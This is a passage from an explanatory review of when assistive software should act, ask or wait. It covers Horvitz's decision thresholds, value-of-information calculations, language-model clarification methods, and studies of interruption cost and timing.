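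Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming some set of utilities. The formula can recover part of that set. If the choice is between asking and acting, a threshold of 0.9 means that the harm of acting wrongly, compared with asking, is nine times the small benefit of not having to answer a question. At 0.7, the harm is a little over twice that benefit. A settings screen could show the question "How many needless questions would you put up with to avoid one unwanted appointment?" and set the threshold to 0.9 if the user answers "nine".

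A fixed threshold is simpler, but it doesn't respond to circumstances. If the user enters 0.9, the program will require that much confidence regardless of the screen size or whether the user is concentrating or idle. With utilities, the program could adjust the threshold itself, which is part of what Horvitz's calculation was meant to provide.

### More than three options

Software usually has more options than acting, asking or doing nothing. For example, it might draft an appointment and leave it at the side of the screen. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help unasked, that the method extends to any number of options. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user has the goal, and the best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest there. Together, the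 highest stretches form the upper envelope of the lines.

To find a threshold, write each option's line as u + pd, where u is its utility when the user doesn't have the goal and d is how much more it is worth when the user does. The lines for options i and j cross at:

p = (u_i − u_j) / (d_j − d_i)

In the example, doing nothing has u = 0.9 and d = −0.6, and asking has u = 0.7 and d = 0.15. Their lines cross at 0.2/0.75 ≈ 0.27, as found above. This crossing is a threshold only if no other line is higher there.

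A fourth option is to leave a draft, with an illustrative utility of 0.92 if the user wants an appointment and 0.6 if not. The software should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 0.27, ask between 0.27 and 0.59, leave a draft between 0.59 and 0.88, and create the appointment itself above 0.88. The draft takes over the top of the range where the software would otherwise ask and the bottom of the range where it would otherwise act. If the draft were worth only 0.86 to a user who wants the appointment, its expected utility would not be the highest at any probability, and the software should never use it. A designer can therefore check whether a feature would ever be worth offering before building it.

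Tang and colleagues also give a condition under which the software moves through its options in a fixed order as the probability rises. If the designer ranks the options from least to most intrusive, d must never decrease along the ranking. The example meets this condition, with values of −0.6, 0.15, 0.32 and 1. They do not assume that asking, assisting and acting always come in that order, since a spoken question can be more intrusive than a draft that appears silently. Before comparing the options, they exclude any action the user has not authorised, so that no expected benefit can outweigh a missing permission.

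### Whether anyone can state the utilities

Few people could say whether an unwanted appointment has a utility of 0 or 0.2. The Office team misjudged how much Clippy would irritate people, which suggests that designers cannot reliably estimate these utilities for users. If the utilities are arbitrary, the thresholds calculated from them are too.

The most direct evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers have studied whether doctors follow the threshold rule. Djulbegovic and colleagues surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, about invented patients who might have a blood clot in the lungs or a relapse of leukaemia. The researchers varied the benefits and harms of treatment between cases, and in the first case for each disease they told respondents the probability above which to treat. Fewer respondents chose to treat when the harms were larger relative to the benefits,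 as the rule predicts.

The researchers then tested which version of the rule best matched individual decisions. An expected-utility threshold, calculated from published benefits and harms, did worse than one that also included the regret each respondent expected to feel about a wrong decision. They conclude that doctors combine calculation with intuition. But the comparison was uneven, because the regret version used each respondent's own ratings, while the expected-utility version used the same published figures for everyone. Some of the regret version's advantage may come from differences in how people value outcomes, which expected utility allows for.

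People can respond sensibly to benefits and harms that someone else sets out, but they seem to find it harder to produce the numbers themselves. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that clinicians' intuitive estimates of their thresholds do not match the thresholds at which they actually treat. If that is also true of office workers, a user who enters 0.9 in LookOut's settings may not get the behaviour they prefer. A program could instead infer the threshold from which offers the user accepts.

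Another reply is that the utilities need not be exact. In the example with two options, suppose the designer guesses 0.2 for an unwanted appointment when the true value is 0. The threshold becomes 0.50 instead of 0.56, so the software makes the wrong choice only for messages whose probability falls between the two. The loss is largest at 0.50, where the expected utility is 0.5 instead of 0.6. It is small because acting and doing nothing are worth nearly the same close to the threshold.

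This defence fails if the guess is far off. A designer who believes that unwanted help is almost harmless, and gives it a utility of 0.8, will set the threshold at about 0.13. The software will then act on a message with a goal probability of 0.2, for an actual expected utility of 0.2, when doing nothing would have had an expected utility of 0.78. A designer can discover an error this large by trying the software on people who resemble its eventual users.

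### Measuring the utilities instead

The 1999 paper has user data only on timing, not on whether LookOut left people better off, and Microsoft's web page for the paper lists no later evaluation. The closest thing to a test of the decision rule came more than 20 years later, when Horvitz co-wrote a study of a different product.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, applied the rule to GitHub Copilot, which uses a language model to suggest code. When a programmer pauses, Copilot displays a suggestion in grey text, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke or reject by continuing to type. The researchers wanted to hide suggestions that weren't worth the interruption. They measured utility in time, so nobody had to rate their own annoyance on a scale from 0 to 1.

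A suggestion costs the time the programmer spends checking it, plus any time spent waiting for it to appear. If the programmer accepts it, they only have to edit it instead of writing the code themselves. Copilot should therefore show a suggestion only if the probability that the programmer will accept it is at least:

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

For example, suppose checking takes 3 seconds, editing takes 10, writing the code by hand takes 30, and there is no wait. A rejected suggestion wastes 3 seconds and an accepted one saves 17, so Horvitz's formula, applied in seconds, gives a threshold of 3/(3 + 17), or 0.15. Asking is not a separate option, because grey text that the programmer can ignore already works like a question.

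The times were also hard to predict. The researchers' best model for predicting how long a programmer would spend checking a given suggestion had an R² of 0.13, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on always predicting the average. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict, and concluded that calculating the full utility was "not currently feasible".

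They avoided the problem by using a lower bound on the threshold. If a designer can be confident that the threshold is never below, for example, 0.05, then it is safe to hide suggestions with a lower chance of acceptance, even if nobody knows the exact threshold for each one. The software will still show some suggestions that waste time, but it won't hide any that would have saved time on average. This is a useful answer to the objection about utilities, because a designer who can't measure a harm exactly may still be able to say that it is at least a certain size.

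Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on records of 168,000 suggestions that Copilot had shown to 535 programmers. They found that the method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. The software could also have avoided generating 13% of these suggestions by deciding beforehand. A programmer who has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, for instance, is unlikely to accept the next one. GitHub has since put a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

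These results show that software can predict many rejections, but not that programmers would finish their work sooner, because the researchers analysed old records and nobody worked with the filtered version. The time saved depends on how long programmers spent looking at the suggestions they rejected, which the researchers couldn't predict. Programmers had also accepted one in 20 of the suggestions that the filter would have hidden, and losing a long, correct block of code could cancel out the time saved by hiding many bad ones.

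Copilot's records don't show what the user is attending to, and a smaller part of the study suggests that this information would improve predictions of acceptance. In earlier work, 21 programmers had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from 12 activities such as thinking about the code. A model given these labels predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% for a model without them. Some of this gain may come from hindsight, since people labelled their activities after accepting or rejecting the suggestion. Still, the result supports Horvitz's view that the value of help depends on what the user is attending to.

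### When the help itself is poor

LookOut estimates the probability that the user has a particular goal, but a person who wants an appointment may not want the one the software has made. Tang and colleagues make this point about any system that compares the probability of need with a fixed threshold. At the same probability, intervening is worth less if the help is poor or risky to carry out, so a fixed threshold isn't guaranteed to give the best decision.

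Suppose LookOut finds a definite time in one email but has to guess the time from a vague phrase in another. The goal probability is 0.65 for both emails. In the first case, the earlier utilities apply, so the threshold is 0.56 and the software should act rather than do nothing. In the second, the appointment will probably need correcting, so u(A,G) might be only 0.6. The benefit of wanted help would then fall from 0.7 to 0.3, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and the software should not act.

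This is an objection to using one threshold for every message, but Horvitz's equations already allow the threshold to vary. The software can estimate how good its help is likely to be, put that estimate into u(A,G), and recalculate the threshold each time. Alternatively, it can follow Mozannar and colleagues and estimate the probability that the user will accept a particular suggestion, which reflects both the user's need for help and the suggestion's quality. However, they found that if the software also uses this probability to choose which suggestion to show, the quality of the suggestions can fall, because people may be more willing to accept a fragment than a complete piece of code.

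The utilities can also change with the evidence for the goal. Someone who has searched through six menus is more likely to want help than someone who has searched through one, and may also gain more from it. *The threshold model revisited* considers the medical version, in which the probability of disease and the utilities of treatment are not independent. The expected utilities may then not be straight lines, and they could cross more than once. If they do, no single threshold is correct, and the software has to compare them directly.

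### Several goals at once

Horvitz's graph covers only one goal, which the user either has or doesn't have. Suppose a colleague writes, "Thursday is getting difficult for me." The user may want to move their meeting (with a probability of 0.45), cancel it (0.40) or leave it alone (0.15). If the software considers only the first possibility, it will ask whether to move the meeting, because 0.45 is within the asking range. The answer will be no 55% of the time, and the software will then have to ask about cancelling.

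The calculation itself extends easily. For each action a, the software adds up the utilities for all the possible goals g, weighted by their probabilities:

eu(a) = Σ p(g|E) × u(a,g)

Suppose the correct action has a utility of 1, a wrong one has a utility of 0, and the utilities of doing nothing and asking are unchanged. The expected utility is then 0.45 for moving the meeting, 0.40 for cancelling it, 0.39 for doing nothing, and 0.83 for asking "Move it or cancel it?" The software assigns a high probability to the user wanting something done, but splits it almost evenly between moving and cancelling, which the version with one goal can't represent.

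A system that chooses among several kinds of help needs a larger table of utilities. If it covered Lumière's 40 problems and could offer help with any one of them, ask or do nothing, it would have 42 options. It would need a utility for each option under each of the 40 problems and for the case where the user has none of them, which makes 1,722 utilities. Designers can fill in most of the table by treating all wrong help as equally bad, but that is a strong assumption, since moving a meeting by mistake is easier to fix than cancelling it.

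LookOut avoided the difficulty by combining viewing the calendar and scheduling into a single goal, since opening the calendar was a sensible start for both. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) turns a similar idea into a general procedure for agents. At each step, the agent predicts the next action under each plausible interpretation of what the user wants. If the predicted actions differ by more than a threshold, it asks the user. If the goal is clear enough but the next action is still uncertain, it checks the facts itself, for example by looking up whether the room is free. Otherwise it goes ahead.

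Asking only when the possible interpretations lead to different actions avoids questions whose answers would not change the next step. But this rule ignores how much harm a wrong choice would do. Two interpretations may lead to different actions that are both harmless, such as opening the calendar by day or by week, and a question would waste the user's time. A small chance that the user wanted something quite different may matter more if the most likely action is to cancel a meeting with a client. The agent still needs some estimate of the utilities to tell these cases apart.

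*Vision* (2026), a proposal for future assistants, suggests that the right response to the same predicted preferences also depends on what the software doesn't know and whether further interaction would settle it. If the software gives equal chances to moving and cancelling because it knows little about this user, asking will probably settle it. If the user hasn't decided yet, they will answer "I don't know", and the software would do better to wait. Horvitz's rule can handle this by giving the question a lower utility when the user is undecided. But the goal probabilities are the same in both cases, so the software would need other evidence that the user is undecided.

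## Working out whether a question is worth asking

A designer can calculate what a question is worth from its possible answers, instead of guessing the utilities of asking as in the Thursday example. Decision theorists call the result the value of information, an idea Ronald Howard set out in 1966.

The software works out the best choice it could make after each answer and averages the utilities of those choices, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the utility of the best choice it could make without asking. It should ask only if the result is larger than the utility lost by asking.

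### What an answer is worth

Suppose the goal probability in the Thursday example is 0.5. If the software has to decide without asking, it should do nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.6. If it asks and the user truthfully says "yes", it creates the appointment, for a utility of 1. If the user truthfully says "no", it does nothing, for a utility of 0.9. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 0.95 and the answer is worth 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35.

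At a goal probability of 0.9, acting at once has an expected utility of 0.9. A truthful answer would raise this to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the answer adds only 0.09.

For a question q with possible answers y, the general formula is:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y|q) × max eu(a|y) − max eu(a)

Here eu(a|y) is the expected utility of action a after the answer y, and each "max" picks the action with the highest expected utility.

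The value of a truthful yes-or-no answer depends on what the software would do without it. If the software would do nothing, the answer is worth p × benefit, because a "yes" leads to help that the user would have missed. If the software would act, the answer is worth (1 − p) × harm, because a "no" prevents unwanted help. With the example's benefit of 0.7 and harm of 0.9, the value peaks at 0.39 when p is at the action threshold of 0.56, and falls to zero when the software is certain either way. If unwanted help did nine times as much harm as wanted help did good, the value would peak at p = 0.9.

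The example's utilities for asking fit this calculation. After a truthful answer, the user ends up with a utility of 1 if they want the appointment and 0.9 if they don't, but the example gives asking a utility of only 0.85 and 0.7. The question itself must therefore reduce utility by 0.15 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

| Goal probability | Best choice without asking | Value of the answer | Average cost of asking | What the software should do |
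|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Do nothing | 0.14 | 0.19 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | Do nothing | 0.35 | 0.18 | Ask |
| 0.9 | Act | 0.09 | 0.16 | Act |

The value of asking equals its cost at 0.27 and 0.82, the ends of the asking range found earlier. Separating the two lets a designer estimate each on its own. The value depends on what the software might get wrong, while the cost depends mainly on what the user is doing when the question arrives.

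### Why uncertainty is a poor reason to ask

Suppose the software hears "yes" and "no" correctly only 80% of the time. At a goal probability of 0.5, the value of the answer falls from 0.35 to 0.19, barely enough to justify asking. At 0.9, hearing "no" lowers the probability to 0.69, which is still above the action threshold. The software would create the appointment whatever it heard, so the question has no value. A user who said "no" and got the appointment anyway would also have good reason to be annoyed.

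A question is not worth asking when every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the software is.

A question can also be worth asking when the software is nearly sure. Suppose the user writes "cancel Thursday", and the software is 98% sure that this means dinner with a client rather than lunch with the team. Suppose also that cancelling the dinner by mistake would do 30 times as much harm as an unwanted appointment, or 27 on the same scale. A question would prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × 27 = 0.54, over three times the loss from asking it. Software that asks only when its confidence drops below 90% would cancel the dinner without asking.

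In *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues at Amazon Alexa address the same problem in large voice assistants, where ambiguity can come from the speech recogniser or from the request itself. They warn that asking about every ambiguity could lead to too many questions, and they propose a model that triggers a question only when the user's satisfaction depends on it.

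### Horvitz and Paek's dialogue systems

LookOut's talking character had to recognise a spoken "sure" or "nah", often through a cheap microphone. To make this more reliable, Horvitz and Tim Paek built DeepListener, which Horvitz and Paek (2001), in *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog*, describe in detail. It distinguished five situations: the user accepted the offer, refused it, was still thinking, made a sound the system could not recognise, or said nothing. It also had five possible actions:

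- carry out the service
- ask the user to repeat what they said
- mention a noise and ask about it
- try to get the user's attention
- confirm that the user wanted to skip the offer.

Horvitz and Paek assigned a utility to each of the 25 combinations. After every reply, a Bayesian network updated the probabilities of the situations, and DeepListener took the action with the highest expected utility.

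The network carried evidence over from one reply to the next. In one session, the user sat about four feet from a laptop in a room with noisy fans. They said "ummm" and then "okay", which the recogniser processed with low confidence, so DeepListener asked for clarification. The user said "yes", and the recogniser's confidence was low again. Together, the two replies provided enough evidence for DeepListener to go ahead, whereas a system that ignored the first might have had to ask again.

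DeepListener also modelled the user's frustration as growing with each explicit step of the exchange, not counting pauses when the user seemed to be thinking. When the exchange went badly for long enough, it stopped asking the user to repeat things, summarised its interpretation of what they had said, and suggested adjusting the microphone or speaking more clearly.

These utilities were still direct judgements about each type of question. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013; presented in 2000) describes a related system, Quartet, that used value of information itself. Quartet checked for four possible problems: the user might not be addressing the system, the system might have recognized the words incorrectly, it might have misinterpreted their meaning, or the user and the system might not be engaged in the same activity.

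Quartet first used expected utility to choose a general response, such as asking the user to repeat something, confirming a guess or troubleshooting. It then used value of information to decide what evidence to seek. When troubleshooting poor speech recognition, for instance, it could suggest another microphone or ask whether other people had entered the area.

The Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for Microsoft's front desks, shows why the source of uncertainty matters when choosing what to ask. A visitor looked into the camera and asked whether to call a friend on the third floor or have the receptionist get him. The speech recogniser garbled the sentence, and the system's best guess, with a probability of about one half, was that the visitor wanted directions. The visitor was clearly paying attention and the main problem was the misheard words, so the system apologised and asked for a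 repeat instead of asking "Do you want directions?" An answer to that question would have been less useful than hearing the original request properly.

Calculating the value of information exactly requires considering every sequence of questions that might follow. Paek and Horvitz used the common shortcut of valuing one question at a time, as if the software had to decide right after the answer. Earlier research on medical diagnosis had found this "greedy" approximation reasonable.

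No published results show whether either system helped. Paek and Horvitz support Quartet with worked examples, and in 2001 they were still pursuing methodical tests of DeepListener against an ordinary voice-command system. They had also set many of the probabilities and utilities by hand, so adapting the method to another task would take a developer a lot of work.

### Letting a language model do the estimating

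Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a language model to supply most of these estimates. The developer provides the possible final actions, a utility for each outcome and a cost c for each question. The model considers a set of possibilities for what the user might want or need, such as a list of diseases a patient might have. At each turn, the agent then does the following:

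1. The model gives a probability for each possibility, based on the conversation so far.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no".
3. It predicts how the user would answer each question under each possibility, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It reads the conversation again with each hypothetical answer added, and gives new probabilities for the possibilities.
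5. The program finds the best action after each answer, averages their expected utilities, and subtracts both c and the expected utility of acting now.
6. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it takes the best action.

Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains, using two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a game of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1 point. In medical diagnosis, it had to choose among 15 conditions after reading part of a real doctor-patient conversation, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10 points. The researchers combined the results of these two tasks into a single score. In flight booking, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In online shopping, the researchers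 removed details from the requests, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt", and another model scored the purchase from 0 to 1.

They compared the method with four simpler ones: asking no questions, asking a fixed number, telling the model to ask when it was uncertain, and asking until the model's stated confidence in its best guess passed a threshold.

One comparison shows how the stakes affect the number of questions worth asking. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent using a 90% confidence threshold asked 17 questions in a guessing game before correctly guessing "alpaca". The value-of-information agent made the same guess after eight, because a ninth question was worth no more than the penalty. In a diagnosis, the confidence agent reached 90% after nine questions and got the answer wrong. With 10 points at stake, the value-of-information agent calculated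 that another question was still worth 0.70, so it continued and reached the right diagnosis after 13. These two cases were chosen, but they match the theory. Even if the 90% confidence were accurate, perfect information would be worth up to 1 point in the diagnosis, compared with 0.1 in the game.

### How strong the results are

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. Their detailed results are less favourable, with the method best or tied for best in nine of 12 combinations of model, task and question cost.

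In the combined animal and medical task, with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. These scores match a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20. The gap of 2.65 is larger than the headline 1.36 because it leaves out the strongest competitor. That agent always asked 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the illness, and it scored 14.40. When the penalty per question is this small, choosing carefully when to stop gains little.

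The 1.36 lead comes from the same task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.05, where the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. But the detailed results for the same model, task and cost give scores of 4.05 and 3.79, a lead of only 0.26.

The method also did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for the best confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The method asks only when the model expects to gain more than the penalty, so if the model's probabilities were right, it should not on average score below an agent that never asks. The loss suggests that the model overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that the models were reasonably calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses.

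The one-question shortcut should have caused the opposite problem in the animal game. With 100 equally likely animals, any truthful yes-or-no answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%. A single question is therefore worth 0.01 and costs 0.05, so an agent using the shortcut should guess immediately. Yet seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal, for a gain of 0.99 at a total cost of 0.35.

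In the alpaca game, the agent avoided this trap because it valued its questions much more highly. It valued one at 0.26 when the model's stated confidence in its best guess was only 5%. If that guess really had a 5% chance, the question could be worth at most 0.10, even with "maybe" as a third possible answer. The comparison is rough because the 0.26 and the 5% come from different prompts. But the model may become too confident when it reads a hypothetical answer, which would partly offset the error from looking only one question ahead.

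### Whether the method is free of parameters

Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free" because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold for each task. However, someone still has to decide that getting a diagnosis right is worth ten times as much as getting an animal right, set the penalty for each question at 0.01 or 0.05, and choose the maximum number of questions. These choices can change the agent's behaviour as much as a threshold would.

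The costs at least have a meaning outside the program, whereas no user could say whether 0.7 or 0.9 is the right confidence threshold for a particular model. The same cost can also apply to several tasks that have different best thresholds.

The experiments make the cost look easier to know than it is, because the researchers usually gave the agent the same figure they used to score it. Their detailed results include some runs where the two figures differed. On the combined task, GPT-4.1 scored 9.10 when it planned with a cost of 0.01 but was scored using 0.05, and 9.07 when it planned with the correct cost. With Gemini, the wrong cost reduced the score from 4.05 to 3.68. An error of this size may therefore be tolerable, at least in these tasks.

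Dong and colleagues describe no human participants. A hidden animal, diagnosis, set of preferences or product stood in for the user, so the experiments couldn't capture people getting bored, misunderstanding a question or giving up. Every question also carried the same penalty, although people may find a tenth question more annoying than a first, as DeepListener's model of frustration assumed. They acknowledge that their penalty is a simplification and suggest refining it through research with users.

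### Training models to ask

This calculation requires new probabilities from the model for every possible answer to every candidate question. A developer can avoid much of this work by training a model directly to ask good questions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different responses and training makes the ones that receive more reward more likely, so what the model learns about asking questions depends on what the developer rewards.

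Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models with a method called CIGAsk. In one of their examples, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, got back only a restatement of the question, and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

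CIGAsk has three rewards. The first is for the accuracy of the final answer, and the second is for useful questions. To calculate the second, a fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the reward grows with the improvement. The third is for deciding correctly when to ask, based on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing for answering one directly.

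On 1,952 questions about financial documents, the larger model scored 0.795 out of 1 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. It asked clarifying questions on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Prompting alone worked badly, with one prompted model asking more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones.

Asking about 26% of clear requests produces many unnecessary questions, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, the model asks about 14 ambiguous and 22 clear requests in every 100, so roughly three in five of its questions are unnecessary. Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked about only six requests in every 100 and still scored 0.736. The full version gains 0.059 per request by asking roughly 30 more questions per 100 requests. The version that asks less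 is better if the inconvenience of each exchange to the user outweighs about a fifth of the value of a correct answer.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model to help agents that carry out customers' requests with software tools. After each tool call, this "clarifier" reads the result and either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is:

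R = [log P(G\*|x, Q, A) − log P(G\*|x)] / L

Here G\* is a written description of the customer's true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. The reward is positive if the exchange raises the model's estimate of the true goal's probability, and staying silent earns zero. A simulated customer gave details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could have earned rewards by asking vague ones.

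In a test with simulated retail and airline customers, agents completed 17.8% of tasks with the trained clarifier and 15.4% without one. The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 for the same model before training. When the researchers rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%, which suggests that a question can look good without helping the agent. The gains from the trained clarifier are small. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so its improvement of three percentage points amounts to one or two tasks per run. Across five agents, the average improvement was 3.7%.

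The two groups disagree about which model should calculate the reward. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, so that the reward reflects what that model has learned. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the reward drift as the model changes. When they tried it, their score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. They ran each version only once, and their task was different, so their result doesn't show that Deng and colleagues made the wrong choice.

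| Method | How it judges a question | Are the stakes included? | Is the user's effort included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Expected improvement in the final action | Yes, as utilities the developer supplies | Yes, as a fixed cost per question |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the reply makes the correct answer more likely, and whether the request was ambiguous | No | Only as a penalty for asking about a clear request |
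| Deng and colleagues | Whether the reply makes the true goal more likely | No | No |

Both training methods measure how much the model learns from a reply, not how much the reply is worth. A detail can make the description of a customer's goal more probable without affecting which tool the agent should use. Deng and colleagues' clarifier would still get a reward for asking about it, however small the improvement and however busy the customer. CIGAsk penalizes the model equally for asking one question or three about a clear request, and doesn't penalize it for asking several about an ambiguous request. A wrong answer also counts the same whether the user is curious or about to file a tax return.

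Training can take the user's effort into account. Li and colleagues compare CIGAsk with SGP, a method by Jonathan Berant and others that uses an adjustable penalty to steer how the model asks for clarification. SGP's developers still need to know how large that penalty should be for a given person at a given moment.

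## The cost of interrupting and the choice of moment

The methods described so far require a number for how much a question or an unwanted offer bothers the user, and designers have usually just picked one. Researchers have also measured how interruptions affect people, and Horvitz's group built systems that estimated the cost of interrupting a particular person at a particular moment. If that cost is high now but will soon fall, software can wait instead of acting, asking or doing nothing.

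### Faster work and more stress

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered three batches of 12 emails, one of them without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" in another room interrupted about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The supervisor's questions were about human resources in one batch and about something unrelated in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

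The researchers expected interruptions to cause more errors and less polite emails, but found no difference in either. More surprisingly, people worked faster when interrupted, and wrote slightly shorter emails. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, they took 22.8 minutes for the undisturbed batch, 20.3 minutes for the batch with related questions and 20.6 minutes for the batch with unrelated ones.

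They also felt more stressed and frustrated when interrupted. On a 20-point scale, average stress was 6.9 for the undisturbed batch and above 9 for both interrupted ones, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. The researchers' explanation is that people who expect interruptions strain themselves by working faster to make up for the time they will lose.

If a designer measured the cost of interrupting in time, as Mozannar and colleagues did with Copilot's suggestions, these interruptions would count as a benefit because people did their main task faster. The designer would have to account for the stress separately, and a keystroke log doesn't record it. Each batch took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep up the faster pace all day.

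### What happens after an alert

*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) studied interruptions in ordinary office work. For two weeks, a program on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees logged which windows they used and when email and instant-message alerts arrived. It recorded 2,267 hours of activity.

People switched to their email program within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts. They responded as quickly to 71% of instant message alerts, and in interviews some said they felt obliged to reply because someone was waiting. After an email alert, they took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. If they had responded to the alert at once, they then took another sixteen and a half minutes to resume the suspended work, defined as spending more than 15 seconds in its window. Two hours after first returning to one of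 those programs, people had still not resumed work in the window they were using just before the alert in 27% of cases.

People took nearly half an hour to resume their work after an email alert, but much of that delay seems to come from looking at email for any reason, and an alert is responsible only for the extra visits it causes. The distinction matters because hardly any offer of help would be worth a delay of nearly half an hour. People who switched to email some minutes after an alert, apparently by their own choice, took about as long to resume their work as those who responded immediately. Everyone the researchers interviewed said they habitually checked their email without being prompted. The times also varied enormously, so a few long absences probably raised the averages a good deal, and the study had no comparison group working without alerts.

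In a later field study, *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) turned off email alerts. Some users then checked their email less often, but others checked it more. For the second group, turning alerts off was disruptive too, because they had to interrupt themselves to find out whether anything had arrived.

The 2007 logs also suggest that people hurried to finish what they were writing before they responded to an email alert. They normally finished 0.8 paragraphs a minute, but between an alert and an immediate response they finished 12.8 a minute. They also went back sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to covered ones. This could be because people keep important work in view, but it is still a reason to prefer a small notice that the user can leave for a few seconds over a dialog box that covers the document.

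### Better and worse moments

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption changes how people feel about it. They first had 25 people watch screen recordings of three computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most viewers agreed on, because a person who has just completed a step has attention to spare, and that the worst would be in the middle of small steps that viewers divided up differently.

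Sixteen students then did the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarising a short video and finding a publication on a professor's web page. An experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and sent a full-screen news story, for which the student had to choose a headline. The story came at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after the student finished a correction and the predicted worst was during one.

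Students rated their annoyance 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best ones, and their frustration 49% higher. (The paper's introduction calls the gap in annoyance a 56% reduction from the worst moment, which would be a larger difference.) They rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took, so the harm was to how people felt rather than to their speed, as in the experiment by Mark and colleagues.

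The useful comparison for a designer is between the best moments and random ones, because a program that ignores timing will interrupt at random, not always at the worst moment. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with only 16 students this difference was not statistically significant. Only the time pressure rating differed significantly between the two. The video task may also have exaggerated the effect of bad timing. Its worst moment came during the video, so the news story covered the picture, and many students turned the sound down until they had answered. Some of their annoyance was probably about missing part of the video.

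The experimenter could recognise the end of a step by watching. This was harder for software because the existing systems for deciding when to interrupt had no information about the user's task, as *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) pointed out.

### LookOut's reading delay

An offer can also come too early. If LookOut proposes an appointment the instant an email opens, the user hasn't yet read what the appointment is for.

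Horvitz had LookOut record how long people spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools by hand. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, rising slowly for short messages, then steeply, and leveling off for long ones. Horvitz's graph for one user covers messages of up to 2,500 bytes, or roughly 400 words, and delays of up to ten seconds.

LookOut came with a default curve based on several users. It could also fit a curve to its own user's habits, or the user could set a fixed delay. Horvitz describes two ways of using such a curve. The first makes the utilities depend on how long the message has been open, so that an early offer is worth less and the action threshold is higher. The second leaves the decision rule unchanged and holds back its result until the user has probably finished reading.

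A program that only postpones its offer is simpler, but it ignores that the delay is evidence about the user's goal as well as about timing. If a user normally opens the calendar after six seconds and has now been looking at the message for 30, they probably don't want an appointment, but the program would still offer to make one.

The curve comes from messages that led people to schedule something, and its only input is message length, so it can't show whether the user is on the telephone or has a visitor. To account for that, software needs to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be right now.

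### Setting an alert against its delay

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) treats every alert as a choice between the cost of interrupting the user now and the cost of delivering the information late. Both costs are uncertain, so the software has to estimate the first from what the user is doing and the second from the content of the message.

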